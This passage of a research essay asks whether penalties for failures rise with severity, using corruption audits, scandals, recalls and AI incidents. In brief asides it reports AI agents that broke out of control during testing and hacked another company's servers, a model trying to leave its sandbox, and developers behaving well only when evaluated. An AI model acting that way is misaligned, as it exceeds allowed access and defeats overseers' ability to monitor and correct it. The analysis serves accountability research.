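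The visa case is weaker evidence than it seems. The White House was reacting to a late report, but Anthropic apparently reported late because it found the incidents only in late September, while reviewing old logs, and not because it was hiding anything.

Even a perfect pattern in so few cases could be luck. Suppose two companies hid something, two did not, and the two that did received the two heaviest sanctions. If concealment made no difference, this would still happen one time in six. With three companies in each group, it would be one time in 20. Real cases also differ in year, industry and jurisdiction, any of which could explain the difference in sanctions.

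Another problem is that we know only about concealment that failed. If hiding a failure costs $10 million when officials find out, and they find out 20% of the time, the expected cost is $2 million, but a study of known cases would put it at $10 million. Vehicle crash reports could provide a better test because researchers could compare complete and incomplete reports of similar injuries under the same rule.

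### Penalties set by courts

Courts can penalise failures that fall below a reporting threshold. California's two claims against OpenAI, unfair competition and public nuisance, come from laws much older than SB 53. In the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. If the court agrees, OpenAI could face a penalty for the harm it risked, even though the harm at Hugging Face was moderate.

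The penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has named. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, the two entities would owe $400,000 together, but it could instead count every misleading statement or every user who saw one. A million violations would bring the total to $5 billion. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic implants, calculated by counting the company's misleading communications.

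A court order may matter more to OpenAI than money. California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety. Florida's attorney general has asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless an outside party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. At least eight states had already sued over a different kind of harm, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged suicide. No court has yet ruled on California's claims.

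Strict liability would tie penalties to harm more directly. It requires a company to pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful, just as a tiger's owner in many places must pay for any injuries the tiger causes. Under the more common negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of causing $100 million in harm, and an extra $3 million of monitoring would halve that chance. The monitoring is worth buying because it prevents $5 million in expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would buy it because it would have to pay for any harm it caused. Under negligence, the developer would buy it only if it expected a court to notice that the monitoring was missing and find this unreasonable. That is doubtful when the developer knows far more about its systems than the court does.

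Strict liability would make the response curve close to proportional, but only for harm that the developer can afford. A developer with $50 billion would pay in full for $10 billion of harm, but only a tenth of the bill for $500 billion of harm. The curve is flat above $50 billion of harm, so the developer has no financial reason to make a huge disaster less severe. Kahn adds that strict liability could restrict open-source AI and push developers into their customers' businesses, because they might prefer to run a service themselves rather than pay for other companies' mistakes with their models.

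Strict liability would also do little about near misses and evaluation findings, because damages depend on harm done. A proposal before the US Senate would partly fill this gap with a duty of care. Merken and Scarcella report that the proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that developers were taking precautions, without waiting for an accident.

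## What public-sector audits show about voters

Brazil's audits of local governments come much closer to isolating the effect of severity on the penalty than regulatory and court cases, which cover only wrongdoing that somebody reported or chose to pursue. A lottery decided which mayors' wrongdoing became public before an election, and auditors recorded what they found whether or not it was newsworthy. Researchers can therefore compare mayors exposed before the vote with equally corrupt mayors exposed after it, at each level of severity. The audits concern corruption rather than AI failures, but no similar lottery among AI developers is known.

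### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how municipalities had spent federal money, choosing the municipalities at random in draws held alongside the national lottery. Between 10 and 15 auditors spent about ten days in each place, checking accounts, inspecting building work and hearing complaints from residents. The government then posted a summary of the findings online and sent it to the media.

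Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, used the audits to study the mayoral elections of October 2004. Of the municipalities drawn in the first 13 lotteries, 373 had a first-term mayor who was eligible to stand again. The findings came out before the election in 205 of them and after it in 168. The later group shows how mayors with comparable records fared when voters had not seen the audit. The two groups had similar incomes, literacy rates and numbers of violations.

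Ferraz and Finan measured severity by counting violations linked to corruption, which they defined as rigged procurement, diverted funds or inflated invoices. The average municipality had 1.74 violations, and at least 73% had one or more. The count is crude because it doesn't reflect how large each violation was. São Francisco do Conde, for example, paid 5 million reais for a road that should have cost about 1 million, and the contractor later gave the mayor an apartment. That counts as one violation, just as a much smaller overpayment would.

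On average, disclosure before the election lowered the chance of re-election by 3.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could easily be zero. (In a 2007 working paper with the same title, Ferraz and Finan had reported a fall of about 20%.) But this average combines a gain for mayors with no violations and a loss for those with several. When the findings came out before the election, voters re-elected about 53% of mayors with no violations, about 20% of those with three and just under 30% of those with four or more. The rate stayed near 40% for almost every number of violations when the findings came out after the election.

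### Slope or threshold

In their preferred model, Ferraz and Finan fitted a straight line and left out the 11 municipalities with more than five violations. With each extra violation, the effect of disclosure on a mayor's chance of re-election fell by 7.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 15-point fall to a 1-point rise. By this estimate, disclosure lowers a mayor's chance by about 7 points with two violations and 14 with three, and raises it by about 7 with none. When they included the 11 municipalities, the drop per violation shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant even at the 10% level.

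They also estimated the effect of disclosure separately for each number of violations, without assuming a linear relationship. The table compares each estimate with the effect at one violation, where disclosure made no clear difference. The intervals are calculated from their standard errors.

| Violations | Change in the chance of re-election, compared with one violation | 95% confidence interval |
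|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 point | −30 to +32 |
| 2 | −25 points | −54 to +4 |
| 3 | −32 points | −70 to +6 |
| 4 or more | −16 points | −49 to +17 |

In these estimates, the penalty appears to have a threshold. Nearly all of the fall comes between one violation and two, and the penalty does not clearly grow after that. Vote shares follow a similar pattern. Among mayors who ran again, the change in vote share since the previous election was 11.7 points worse for those with two violations than for those with one, but only 5.2 points worse for those with three and 4.5 points worse for those with four or more.

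But the data are far too sparse to confirm it. Every interval in the table includes zero, and the differences between levels are not jointly significant for either re-election or the change in vote share. Ferraz and Finan had roughly 37 mayors in each of four groups (one or two violations, disclosed before or after the vote), and a study would need about 120 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point jump at the second violation.

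Ferraz and Finan write that voters punished only mayors who exceeded the median level of corruption, which was one violation. This result does not require a threshold. It would also appear if support fell by the same amount with each additional violation, so that mayors who were less corrupt than voters expected gained votes and those who were more corrupt lost them.

The best evidence for a steady slope comes from a regression in a footnote, which allows the slope to change at three and five violations. Up to three, the penalty grew by 12.5 points with each violation, with a standard error of 5.4, which is statistically significant. But the researchers chose those two points after looking at the graph, which makes the fit look better than it is, as searching for a break does. The audits give fairly good evidence that voters punished three violations more than none. They don't show whether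 the penalty rose steadily or jumped between zero and three violations, or whether it levelled off after that.

### What local radio added

The penalty depended heavily on whether a municipality had a local AM radio station, as 27% did. It grew by about 11 points for each extra violation in municipalities with one station, but hardly changed with severity in those without one. The difference between those slopes, 11.8 points with a standard error of 4.5, is one of the firmest results in the study.

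Radio also helped honest mayors. In a municipality with one station, disclosure raised the chance of re-election by 17 percentage points if auditors had found no corruption and lowered it by 16 percentage points if they had found three violations.

Unlike the timing of audits, the presence of a radio station was not random, so other characteristics of these municipalities could explain the difference. Ferraz and Finan tested several possible explanations, including literacy, income, inequality and political competition, and the result held. It also held when they used the share of households that owned a radio. Newspapers and television made no clear difference, probably because few people in small municipalities read newspapers and television carried little local news.

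Voters also heard about the audits from politicians. Ferraz and Finan quote a newspaper report that the mayor of Viçosa lost by 200 votes to a rival who had shown the audit report on a large screen downtown. The measured penalty therefore includes the effect of publicity from people who had a reason to spread the findings. A developer whose failure appears on page 150 of a system card might face almost no penalty until a competitor or journalist publicises it.

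### Mexico: voters who stayed at home

Voting is compulsory in Brazil, but many people abstain in Mexico, where Chong, De La O and colleagues (2015) ran the experiment reported in *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?* A week before the 2009 municipal elections, their teams delivered flyers to homes in 450 voting precincts across 12 municipalities. In a randomly chosen third of those precincts, the flyer gave the percentage of a federal infrastructure fund that the mayor had spent corruptly, according to federal auditors. The other flyers described the same fund without mentioning corruption, so the researchers could separate the effect of the corruption figure from the effect of receiving a flyer.

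The corruption figure reduced turnout by 1.3 percentage points, from 52%. The mayor's party lost votes equal to 0.43% of registered voters, and its challengers lost 0.86%. The challengers had started with about twice as many votes, so both sides lost about 2.5% of their support and the mayor's party was no worse off relative to its rivals. (Mexican mayors could not stand again at the time, so voters could punish only the party.)

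The effects varied with the level of corruption on the flyer. The changes below are in percentage points of registered voters.

| Share of the fund spent corruptly | Municipalities | Turnout | Votes for the mayor's party | Votes for challengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 33% | 8 | −1.78 | −0.67 | −1.10 |
| 33% to 66% | 2 | −0.30 | 0.00 | −0.29 |
| Above 66% | 2 | −7.12 | −2.65 | −4.47 |

The apparent threshold in the last row comes from only two municipalities, Tonalá at 67% and Tlajomulco de Zúñiga at 100%. Tonalá's figure is much closer to that of Tlaquepaque, which falls below the cut-off at 61%, than to Tlajomulco's. The jump is statistically significant and the data cover hundreds of precincts, but the level of corruption differs only between municipalities, so anything unusual about Tonalá and Tlajomulco could have produced it.

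Chong and colleagues also report that turnout fell by 12 points at the median level of corruption, 54%. This appears to be a mistake, because the calculation in their footnote uses the slope of the fitted curve instead of its height. The height gives a fall of about 0.7 points at 54%, much closer to the middle row of the table.

The researchers explain the challengers' losses by suggesting that voters who learn of serious corruption may decide that no politician can stay out of it. Challengers lost more if they had served in the local congress, whose members Mexicans held in low regard. This resembles the spillover between algorithms described earlier. If users reacted to AI failures this way, a careful developer would gain little from a rival's disaster, and some people would use AI less.

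### Mexico: revelations that helped the party in power

Arias, Larreguy and colleagues (2022), in *Priors Rule*, ran a similar experiment before Mexico's 2015 elections and found that leaflets about misspending raised the ruling party's vote share by 2 points on average. They studied 678 precincts in 26 municipalities and delivered leaflets in 400 of the precincts. Each leaflet gave the share of the infrastructure fund that the municipality had misspent, which ranged from 0% to 58% and averaged 21%.

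They explain the gain with a model of how voters learn. Voters expect some level of wrongdoing, μ, and then see a reported level, s. Their new estimate is:

New estimate = μ + κ(s − μ)

Here κ, which is between 0 and 1, is the weight voters give the report. It is high if the report is precise and low if voters were already sure of their opinion. Suppose voters expected 40% of the money to be misspent, the figure in the leaflet is 21%, and κ is 0.5. Their estimate falls to 30.5%, and the party gains votes despite the reported misspending. If voters had expected 5%, the same leaflet would raise their estimate to 13%, and the party would lose votes.

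Mexican voters expected a lot of wrongdoing. In precincts that received no leaflets, about 60% of people rated the ruling party's misconduct as medium to very high. The party gained most where voters had thought worst of it beforehand, where they were least sure of their opinion, and where the audit found little wrong.

Some of the evidence is indirect. Arias and colleagues could not afford a survey before the election, so they estimated what voters had believed from a survey taken afterwards in precincts that received no leaflets. The leaflets did not change people's opinion of the party on average, which leaves the 2-point gain partly unexplained. The researchers suggest that voters dislike uncertainty and preferred a party they knew more about.

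In the same model, people vote only if they see enough difference between the parties to justify the trip. The model therefore predicts that mildly bad news about a party will make its lukewarm supporters indifferent, so they stay at home. Very bad news will lead some of them to vote for the other party and bring out people who would otherwise have abstained. In the experiment, turnout fell by about 1 percentage point where the leaflet reported misspending of 20% to 30%, and rose by about half a point where it reported either 0% or more than 50%.

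This conflicts with Chong and colleagues' result that the worst revelations cut turnout the most. Arias and colleagues argue that voters in the earlier experiment may have expected very high corruption and so learned little. That explanation does not fit the two worst municipalities well, since the flyers there made people 36 points more likely to call their local government dishonest. However, only 15 precincts in the follow-up survey had received the corruption flyer, so that estimate is based on very few places.

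### Condemning corruption and voting against it

Arias and colleagues' experiment was one of a set of trials that researchers in several countries designed together so that they could pool the results. *Voter Information Campaigns and Political Accountability* (Dunning and colleagues, 2019) pooled them and found no overall effect on how people voted. Arias and colleagues describe the other trials' evidence on beliefs as fairly inconclusive, possibly because those trials focused more on whether news was good or bad than on how far it differed from what voters expected. If some voters expected worse and others better, their reactions could cancel out.

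Another of the trials, reported in *Norms versus Action* (Boas, Hidalgo and Melo, 2019), compared what Brazilian voters say with what they do. Voters condemned an imaginary mayor whose accounts the auditors had rejected, but telling them that their own mayor's accounts had been rejected made little difference to how they voted. Boas, Hidalgo and Melo suggest that voters care about honesty but care more about other things when they vote, such as jobs and health services.

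Incerti's *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (2020) combined the results of many experiments and found that corrupt candidates lost a great deal of support in surveys but almost none in field experiments with real elections. Part of the reason is that survey respondents give up nothing by condemning a corrupt candidate and look respectable for doing so, while real voters may have to give up a preferred party or a useful local politician.

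Field experiments can also understate the reaction, because many people never read the leaflet. In Arias and colleagues' experiment, people in precincts with leaflets were only 25 percentage points more likely to remember receiving one than people in precincts without them. If the leaflets affected only that additional 25%, the average gain of 2 points would be 8 points among them. But this correction only multiplies the measured effect, so it can't turn an average of zero into a penalty.

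Brazil's lottery audits are also a real-world test, and voters did impose penalties in response. The most plausible reason is that the findings spread widely. A voter who finds a leaflet at home doesn't know whether anyone else has read it, whereas local radio reaches the whole town and rival candidates repeat the news. Arias and colleagues also note that the largest effects usually come from studies involving mass media.

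Most of the evidence on AI users has the same weakness as the survey experiments on corruption, because people give up nothing by saying they would stop using an assistant. ChatGPT's use grew after the Hugging Face breach, as one would expect if AI users, like voters, are less likely to act on a failure than they say they are, although there are other explanations for the growth.

### Whether audits change conduct

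Audits could improve officials' behaviour even if voters mostly ignore them. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, also studied the Brazilian audit lotteries and found modestly less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those facing their first audit. They attribute most of the reduction to fear of legal consequences rather than of losing elections. Brazil's auditors send their reports to public prosecutors as well as the media, so an audit can lead to a court case.

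The audits posed a weak electoral threat to mayors. The lotteries covered about 5,060 municipalities, and the government published 376 audits before the 2004 election, so a mayor had about a 7% chance of being exposed by then. If exposure of three violations lowers the chance of re-election by 14 percentage points, the expected loss is about 1 point, which would deter few mayors from taking a large bribe.

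Puerto Rico's audits followed a schedule, so mayors could predict when the next one would come. In *Monitoring Corruptible Politicians*, Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016) found that audits published shortly before an election reduced corruption in the short term and helped voters hold mayors to account. By later rounds, however, corruption in those municipalities was about the same as in others. One interpretation is that mayors behaved well only when they expected voters to see the results. An AI developer that knew when an outside evaluator would visit could do the same.

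### From mayors to AI developers

Of these findings, the role of expectations should transfer best. Voters rewarded mayors who turned out less corrupt than expected, and they punished a given level of corruption less if they had already expected it. There is no obvious reason why users or investors would differ. In the cyber-attack studies, companies lost less from later attacks than from a first one, which suggests that investors respond similarly. Publicity probably matters in the same way.

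A mayor faces voters on a known date, so bad news that arrives the day after an election can't lose him votes until the next one, if he can stand again. Users can cancel on any day, and investors in a listed company can sell within seconds. A developer therefore gains less than a mayor from delaying bad news past a particular date, although the weeks before a share sale or a major product launch are similar to those before an election. Users can also use a product less without leaving it, or pay for two at once, whereas a voter has one vote for mayor.

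Officials are also less directly responsible for AI failures. The Brazilian voters were judging the mayor in charge of the money. Officials who failed to prevent an AI failure can blame the developer, so their electoral penalty is probably smaller than a corrupt mayor's.

The audits also measured conduct against known rules. Brazilian law already required competitive bids, so an auditor who found a contract awarded without them could record a violation. Most AI evaluation findings have no comparable rules. Two auditors who watched a model try to leave its sandbox might disagree on whether to record a violation, a near miss or a useful test result. Without an agreed count, nobody can measure how the penalty changes with severity.

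The greatest difference from Brazil's audits is that AI failures do not become public at random. A regulator could copy Brazil's method by inspecting a random sample of each developer's test runs and publishing the results on random dates. But the sample would probably include few serious failures, which are much rarer in ordinary test runs than corruption was in Brazil. An auditor who inspected 1,000 random runs from the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six that reached real systems.

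## Why some scandals bring heavy penalties and others none

A scandal is a failure that attracts wide attention and is blamed on someone. Severity alone does not determine whether a failure becomes one. Anthropic's agent angered the White House with visa applications that nobody processed. The Dutch tax authority, by contrast, pushed thousands of families into debt for years before most of the country noticed.

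*The Electoral Consequences of Corruption*, a review of research on voters, divides their response to corruption into three stages. Voters have to learn about the wrongdoing, blame the politician for it, and act on that judgement. If any stage fails, the politician may escape punishment.

The same stages can explain why equally severe failures bring very different penalties. Suppose 30% of a developer's customers hear about a failure, 40% of those blame the developer, and 25% of those who blame it leave. The developer loses 3% of its customers. If heavy coverage and an official finding raise the first two figures to 90% and 80% for the same failure, the developer loses 18%, six times as many.

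Penalties could jump when officials confirm a failure and the press covers it heavily, when the victims are people who do business with the company, or when complaints accumulate over several years.

### Coverage and criminal charges in Spain

Scandals involving Spanish mayors are a useful test of how coverage and confirmation affect penalties, because the scandals were similar. Most involved bribes from builders who wanted changes to land-use plans during the housing boom of the early 2000s. *Corruption scandals, voter information, and accountability* (Costas-Pérez, Solé-Ollé and Sorribas-Navarro, 2012) found that mayors lost up to 14% of the vote if they faced charges and extensive coverage, but lost nothing if the courts had dismissed the case.

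Their 2011 working paper, *Corruption Scandals, Press Reporting, and Accountability*, gives a fuller breakdown, with slightly different figures. It compares 241 municipalities that had their first scandal before the 2007 elections with 4,360 that had never had one. The scandals reduced the governing parties' vote share by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

The loss depended on the number of news reports. Scandals with five to ten reports did no more damage than those with fewer than five. Above ten reports, the loss jumped from 2.7 points to 8.8, and passing twenty made no further difference. This pattern looks much more like a threshold of attention than a steady increase, though the cutoff is probably not exactly ten reports.

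Newspapers may write more about worse scandals. To check this, the researchers used a smaller sample of 133 municipalities for which experts had recorded what prosecutors and courts did. The table shows the change in the governing parties' vote share.

| What prosecutors and courts had done | Up to ten news reports | More than ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.4 points | −7.1 points |
| Begun an investigation, filed charges or convicted | −6.7 points | −12.4 points |
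| Received a complaint from opponents, or closed the case without a conviction | +3.7 points | −2.0 points |

Wide coverage adds 5.7 points to the loss in every row because the model uses the same coverage effect throughout. When Costas-Pérez and colleagues dropped that assumption, the loss from a widely covered scandal without any legal action was 4.2 points instead of 7.1. So coverage still mattered, but less when there was no legal action.

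Legal action is also an imperfect measure of confirmation, since prosecutors are more likely to bring charges when the wrongdoing is serious. The cases that collapsed are better evidence that voters care about confirmation, because voters seem to have concluded that the mayors involved were victims of a smear. A conviction did no more damage than a formal accusation, although only about three scandals in the sample had led to a conviction.

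Scandals did less damage when local newspapers covered them heavily too, possibly because local councils often helped to fund those papers. In Brazil, by contrast, local radio made the penalty much larger. Voters elsewhere may also distinguish less between alleged and confirmed wrongdoing. In the United States, they appear to react to alleged campaign-finance violations as strongly as to convictions, and the press often reports an allegation without reporting how the case ended.

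AI developers could face a similar pattern. An investigation by a state attorney general might hurt a developer well before any verdict. If a regulator looked into a failure and found nothing wrong, the developer could end up better off than if there had been no investigation.

### Customers, investors and outsiders

Who bears the harm can matter more to investors than how large the harm is. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examines 40 cases in which UK authorities penalised a listed company for financial misconduct between 2001 and 2011. The authorities usually said nothing until a case was over, then announced the wrongdoing and the fine together. Investors therefore learned almost everything on one day, which makes the effect on the share price easier to measure than in the United States, where news of a case can emerge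 over years.

In 26 of the cases, the company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products. In the other 14 it had wronged outsiders, for example by failing to check for money laundering. The reputational loss is the fall in the company's value beyond what it had to pay.

| Average, as a share of the company's value | Customers or investors wronged | Outsiders wronged |
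|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine and compensation | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None (a gain of 0.43%) |

The small gain after wrongs to outsiders could easily be due to chance. Armour and colleagues suggest that it may also reflect relief that the regulator had not found something worse. The gap between the two groups is statistically significant, but it shrank from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5 after they accounted for company size, industry, the size of the payment and whether the case came after the financial crisis began.

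Their results also allow a test of severity, because the regulator was supposed to set larger fines for more serious breaches. Larger payments did not go with larger reputational losses, and the estimate implies that the total fall in share price was almost the same whatever the company had to pay. This would mean that investors responded about equally to minor and serious breaches, but the evidence is weak. Half of the payments were no more than about 0.01% of the company's value, so they may have varied too little for investors to care.

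Accounting fraud brings much larger losses. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined 585 US companies that faced federal enforcement for misrepresenting their finances. These companies lost an average of 38% of their market value as the news came out. Karpoff and colleagues divide the loss into three parts:

- About 9 percentage points came from investors learning that the company had been worth less than its accounts implied.
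- About 3 points came from expected fines and lawsuits.
- About 25 points came from lost reputation, meaning that investors expected customers, suppliers and lenders to offer the company worse terms.

The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. In the British cases it was about nine times the average fine, or about five times the fine and compensation together. Both studies calculate the reputational loss as whatever is left after subtracting the costs they can identify, so it also includes the effect of any other worry investors had. Armour and colleagues checked whether investors were instead reacting to profits the company would lose by ending the misconduct, and found no sign of it.

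The American losses are larger partly because Karpoff and colleagues add up the share-price falls after several announcements, but accounting fraud is also more serious than most of the British offences. Severity may therefore matter a lot when companies harm their own investors and hardly at all when they harm outsiders.

Hugging Face was an outsider in this sense when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. If investors and customers responded as they did in the British cases, OpenAI's reputation could have suffered more from leaking 53 ChatGPT users' images than from the much more severe breach.

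But the comparison with money laundering is imperfect, because a bank that fails to check where a stranger's money came from may still look after its customers' savings well. An AI agent that breaks into another company might also break into the systems of the customer running it, so the failure is evidence about the product customers are buying. Companies that give agents access to their own systems have more reason to worry than someone who uses ChatGPT to write emails. OpenAI might therefore lose some business customers over a breach that most individual users ignored.

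If reputation gives companies little reason to protect outsiders, fines and lawsuits have to do more of the work. In a column for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo argue that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties. California's AI safety law does not make this distinction, and its maximum fine of $1 million per violation could not replace a reputational loss of 2.31%, which for a company worth $1 trillion would be $23 billion. (The real figure for so large a company would probably be smaller, since bigger companies in the British sample lost proportionately less.)

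### Years of complaints in the Netherlands and Australia

In two government scandals, severe failures in automated decisions about benefits continued for a long time without much response. Neither system resembled a frontier AI model.

The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to choose some childcare-benefit claims for closer checks, and the algorithm treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials also made parents repay the whole year's benefit, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros, if they could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs.

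In March 2017 a lawyer at the authority advised that it had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them, but managers did not follow her advice. That August the national ombudsman reported that the authority had treated 232 families unfairly and recommended compensation, again with little effect. Journalists and two members of parliament kept pursuing the case. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court abandoned its earlier support for the all-or-nothing rule, and the responsible junior minister resigned that December.

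The largest response followed a parliamentary report in December 2020, which described an "unprecedented injustice". By then, officials thought that about 26,000 parents might have suffered. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000 and resigned in January 2021, 41 months after the ombudsman's report. The resignation was a heavy political penalty, but voters imposed almost no further penalty. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party gained a seat in the election two months later, and he stayed in office.

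Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their income. It took a person's annual income from tax records and often assumed they had earned it evenly through the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost their job, and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. The scheme would assume they had earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those when they earned nothing, and could then demand the benefits back.

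Complaints became national news within months of the scheme's expansion in 2016. In March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that this kind of averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and few people heard about such rulings because the tribunal did not publish them. The scheme continued, and voters re-elected the government in May 2019.

The response grew after November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful. In May 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million to about 373,000 people. A class action settlement followed, then a royal commission, which called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. A further settlement of A$475 million came in 2025. The government that ran the scheme lost the 2022 election, but voters had many other reasons to reject it.

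Neither affair fits the idea that penalties follow once harm passes a certain threshold. Much of the harm to Dutch families took place years before the government resigned, and people learned its extent only later. The number of known victims rose from 232 families to thousands, and politicians may have been responding to that increase. But journalists and members of parliament had to draw attention to the affair before anyone produced the larger estimate, so attention probably came first.

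Attention alone was not enough either. Robodebt was in the news in early 2017, nearly three years before the government backed down. The Dutch ombudsman confirmed the failure in 2017, but the findings got much less attention then than they did later. In both countries the response grew when an official finding coincided with wide attention, as in the Spanish elections. The Federal Court case also had a more direct effect than any scandal, because the government could hardly keep collecting debts on a basis it had conceded was unlawful.

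Two famous cases cannot show why some scandals bring heavy penalties and others none. People remember these two because they eventually drew a strong response, and similar scandals may have led to rulings and headlines but no response.

Repeated failures do not always lead to larger penalties. In Spain, mayors with scandals in two consecutive terms lost no votes after the second. Costas-Pérez and colleagues think this is because only very popular mayors survived the first. Costas-Pérez (2014) later found that repeated scandals led more people to abstain, but only among voters who did not identify with a party. The governing party's core supporters did not recognise the corruption as such. A developer that fails repeatedly could likewise keep its most loyal users while others give up on AI products in general.

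### Product recalls and graded severity

Research on product recalls tests the effect of severity more directly, because safety officials often grade the hazard without regard to how investors react. It also shows that some of the evidence is fragile.

*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) found that recalls of cars and drugs cost shareholders far more than the direct expense, by one later account about twelve times as much. Rival manufacturers lost value too. But when Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) corrected problems in the sample of car recalls, they found little evidence of a significant loss to either the manufacturers or their rivals. The most severe recalls may still cause large losses. After Firestone's 2000 recall of tyres linked to fatal rollovers of Ford Explorers, Ford and Firestone's parent company, Bridgestone, both lost far more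 value than the direct cost of the recall.

US officials classify food recalls by hazard, so the penalties for different levels of hazard can be compared. A recall is Class I if there is a reasonable probability that eating the food will cause serious harm or death, and Class II or III if the danger is smaller. In *Market Incentives for Safe Foods*, Thomsen and McKenzie (2001) studied meat and poultry recalls from 1982 to 1998. They found that shareholders lost a significant amount after recalls for serious hazards, but found no evidence of a loss after less serious ones.

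Later research by Pozo and Schroeder (2015) supports the same conclusion. According to Food Processing's *What food firms need to know about meat and poultry recalls*, share prices fell by an average of 0.63% within five days of a recall, and by 1.15% if there was a health hazard. The 0.63% average includes the hazardous recalls, so the average fall after non-hazardous recalls must have been smaller. This is fairly good evidence that penalties rise with severity, though they could either jump at Class I or rise steadily.

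The evidence on medical devices is less consistent. *Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry* found no significant overall loss from recalls between 2002 and 2005. Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *Health Innovation Professor's Research Finds CEO Stock Ownership Affects Medical Device Recall* describes a larger study of 2,144 recalls, which found that waiting three more weeks to start a recall nearly doubled the average penalty. The effect was strongest for severe defects and not significant for minor ones. Investors may therefore punish a severe defect mainly when the company seems slow to deal with it, although companies might also take longer over defects that are harder to fix.

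Recalls can also hurt rivals. In 2007 US regulators announced 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, mostly because of lead. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman found that sales of the types of toy involved fell unusually far that Christmas. Manufacturers that had recalled nothing also lost sales of toys for young children. Parents could not easily test a toy for lead, so it made sense to avoid the whole category. Most customers are similarly unable to test an AI model for dangerous behaviour.

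When US companies restated their accounts between 1997 and 2002, rivals' share prices fell by only 0.34% on average, but the losses added up because there were about twelve rivals for every company that restated. The frontier AI industry has only a few large developers, so each could lose more from another's failure.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or with less clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that seemed to show children.

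Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did the same the next day. The UK's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one on 14 January. The European Commission opened proceedings later that month. X first limited image generation to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks within about a month.

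Coverage seems to have mattered more than official confirmation. The two countries blocked Grok before any court or regulator had ruled against xAI. They had little need to wait for a ruling, because Grok posted many of the images publicly and anyone could check them. But in the Hugging Face breach, only OpenAI could establish from its own records what its agents had done. Official confirmation probably matters most when outsiders cannot see the evidence themselves.

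Investors responded much as one would expect given who the victims were. Most of the women pictured were not xAI customers, even if they used X, and the users who requested the images got what they asked for. By analogy with the British cases, xAI should have faced a severe reaction from officials but little reputational loss among investors. On 6 January, during the scandal, it announced that it had raised $20 billion, and in February SpaceX bought it at a valuation of about $250 billion. Neither deal is strong evidence, because investors had probably agreed to the funding before the scandal began and Elon Musk controlled both companies in the February deal.

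The effect of accumulation is harder to judge. In May 2025 journalists reported that Grok would partly undress women in photographs, and in August they found that its video generator would produce topless clips of Taylor Swift. Officials did little until the number of images rose sharply in December, which made the harm both worse and much more visible. Weekly counts of images and news reports for 2025 would help separate the effects of severity and visibility, especially if one count rose without the other in some weeks.

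The images of children could also explain the jump. Sexual images of children are illegal in most countries, while laws on altered pictures of adults vary much more. If officials acted because of the images of children, they were responding to the kind of harm rather than the number of pictures, and a million more bikini pictures of adults might not have had the same effect.

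## Whether owning up costs less than being found out

A developer that discovers a failure in its own system can announce it or keep quiet and risk someone else finding it. The disclosure discount is the penalty after exposure minus the penalty after self-disclosure of the same failure. If the penalty is 50 when a journalist reveals the failure and 30 when the developer announces it, the discount is 20. The discount is negative if people punish self-disclosure more heavily than exposure, perhaps because self-disclosure removes any doubt about who was at fault.

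### Why real cases mislead

Comparing companies that confessed with companies that others exposed can overstate or understate how much confessing reduces the penalty, because companies choose what to confess.

Suppose the penalty for a failure is always 10 times its severity, whether the company announces it or someone else exposes it, so the true discount for owning up is zero. If the failures companies announce have an average severity of 3, and those others expose average 7, the average penalties will be 30 and 70. A researcher who ignored severity would report a discount of 40.

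Confessing could reduce a company's penalty and still appear to make no difference if companies confess only when a leak seems certain, which happens mostly with severe failures. For example, if the penalty is 10 points per unit of severity, minus 20 points for confessing, then confessed failures with an average severity of 6 and exposed failures with an average severity of 4 would both have an average penalty of 40 points.

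Adjusting for severity would fix both examples, but it wouldn't account for the possibility that companies that confess are also more careful in general. Comparisons of regulators' sanctions have the same problem.

When a failure is exposed, people may also learn that the developer knew about it and hid it, as officials did with Cruise's crash reports. Part of the difference between how they respond to exposure and to voluntary disclosure is then a penalty for hiding the failure, which a developer that hadn't noticed it might avoid.

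### Experiments on announcing bad news first

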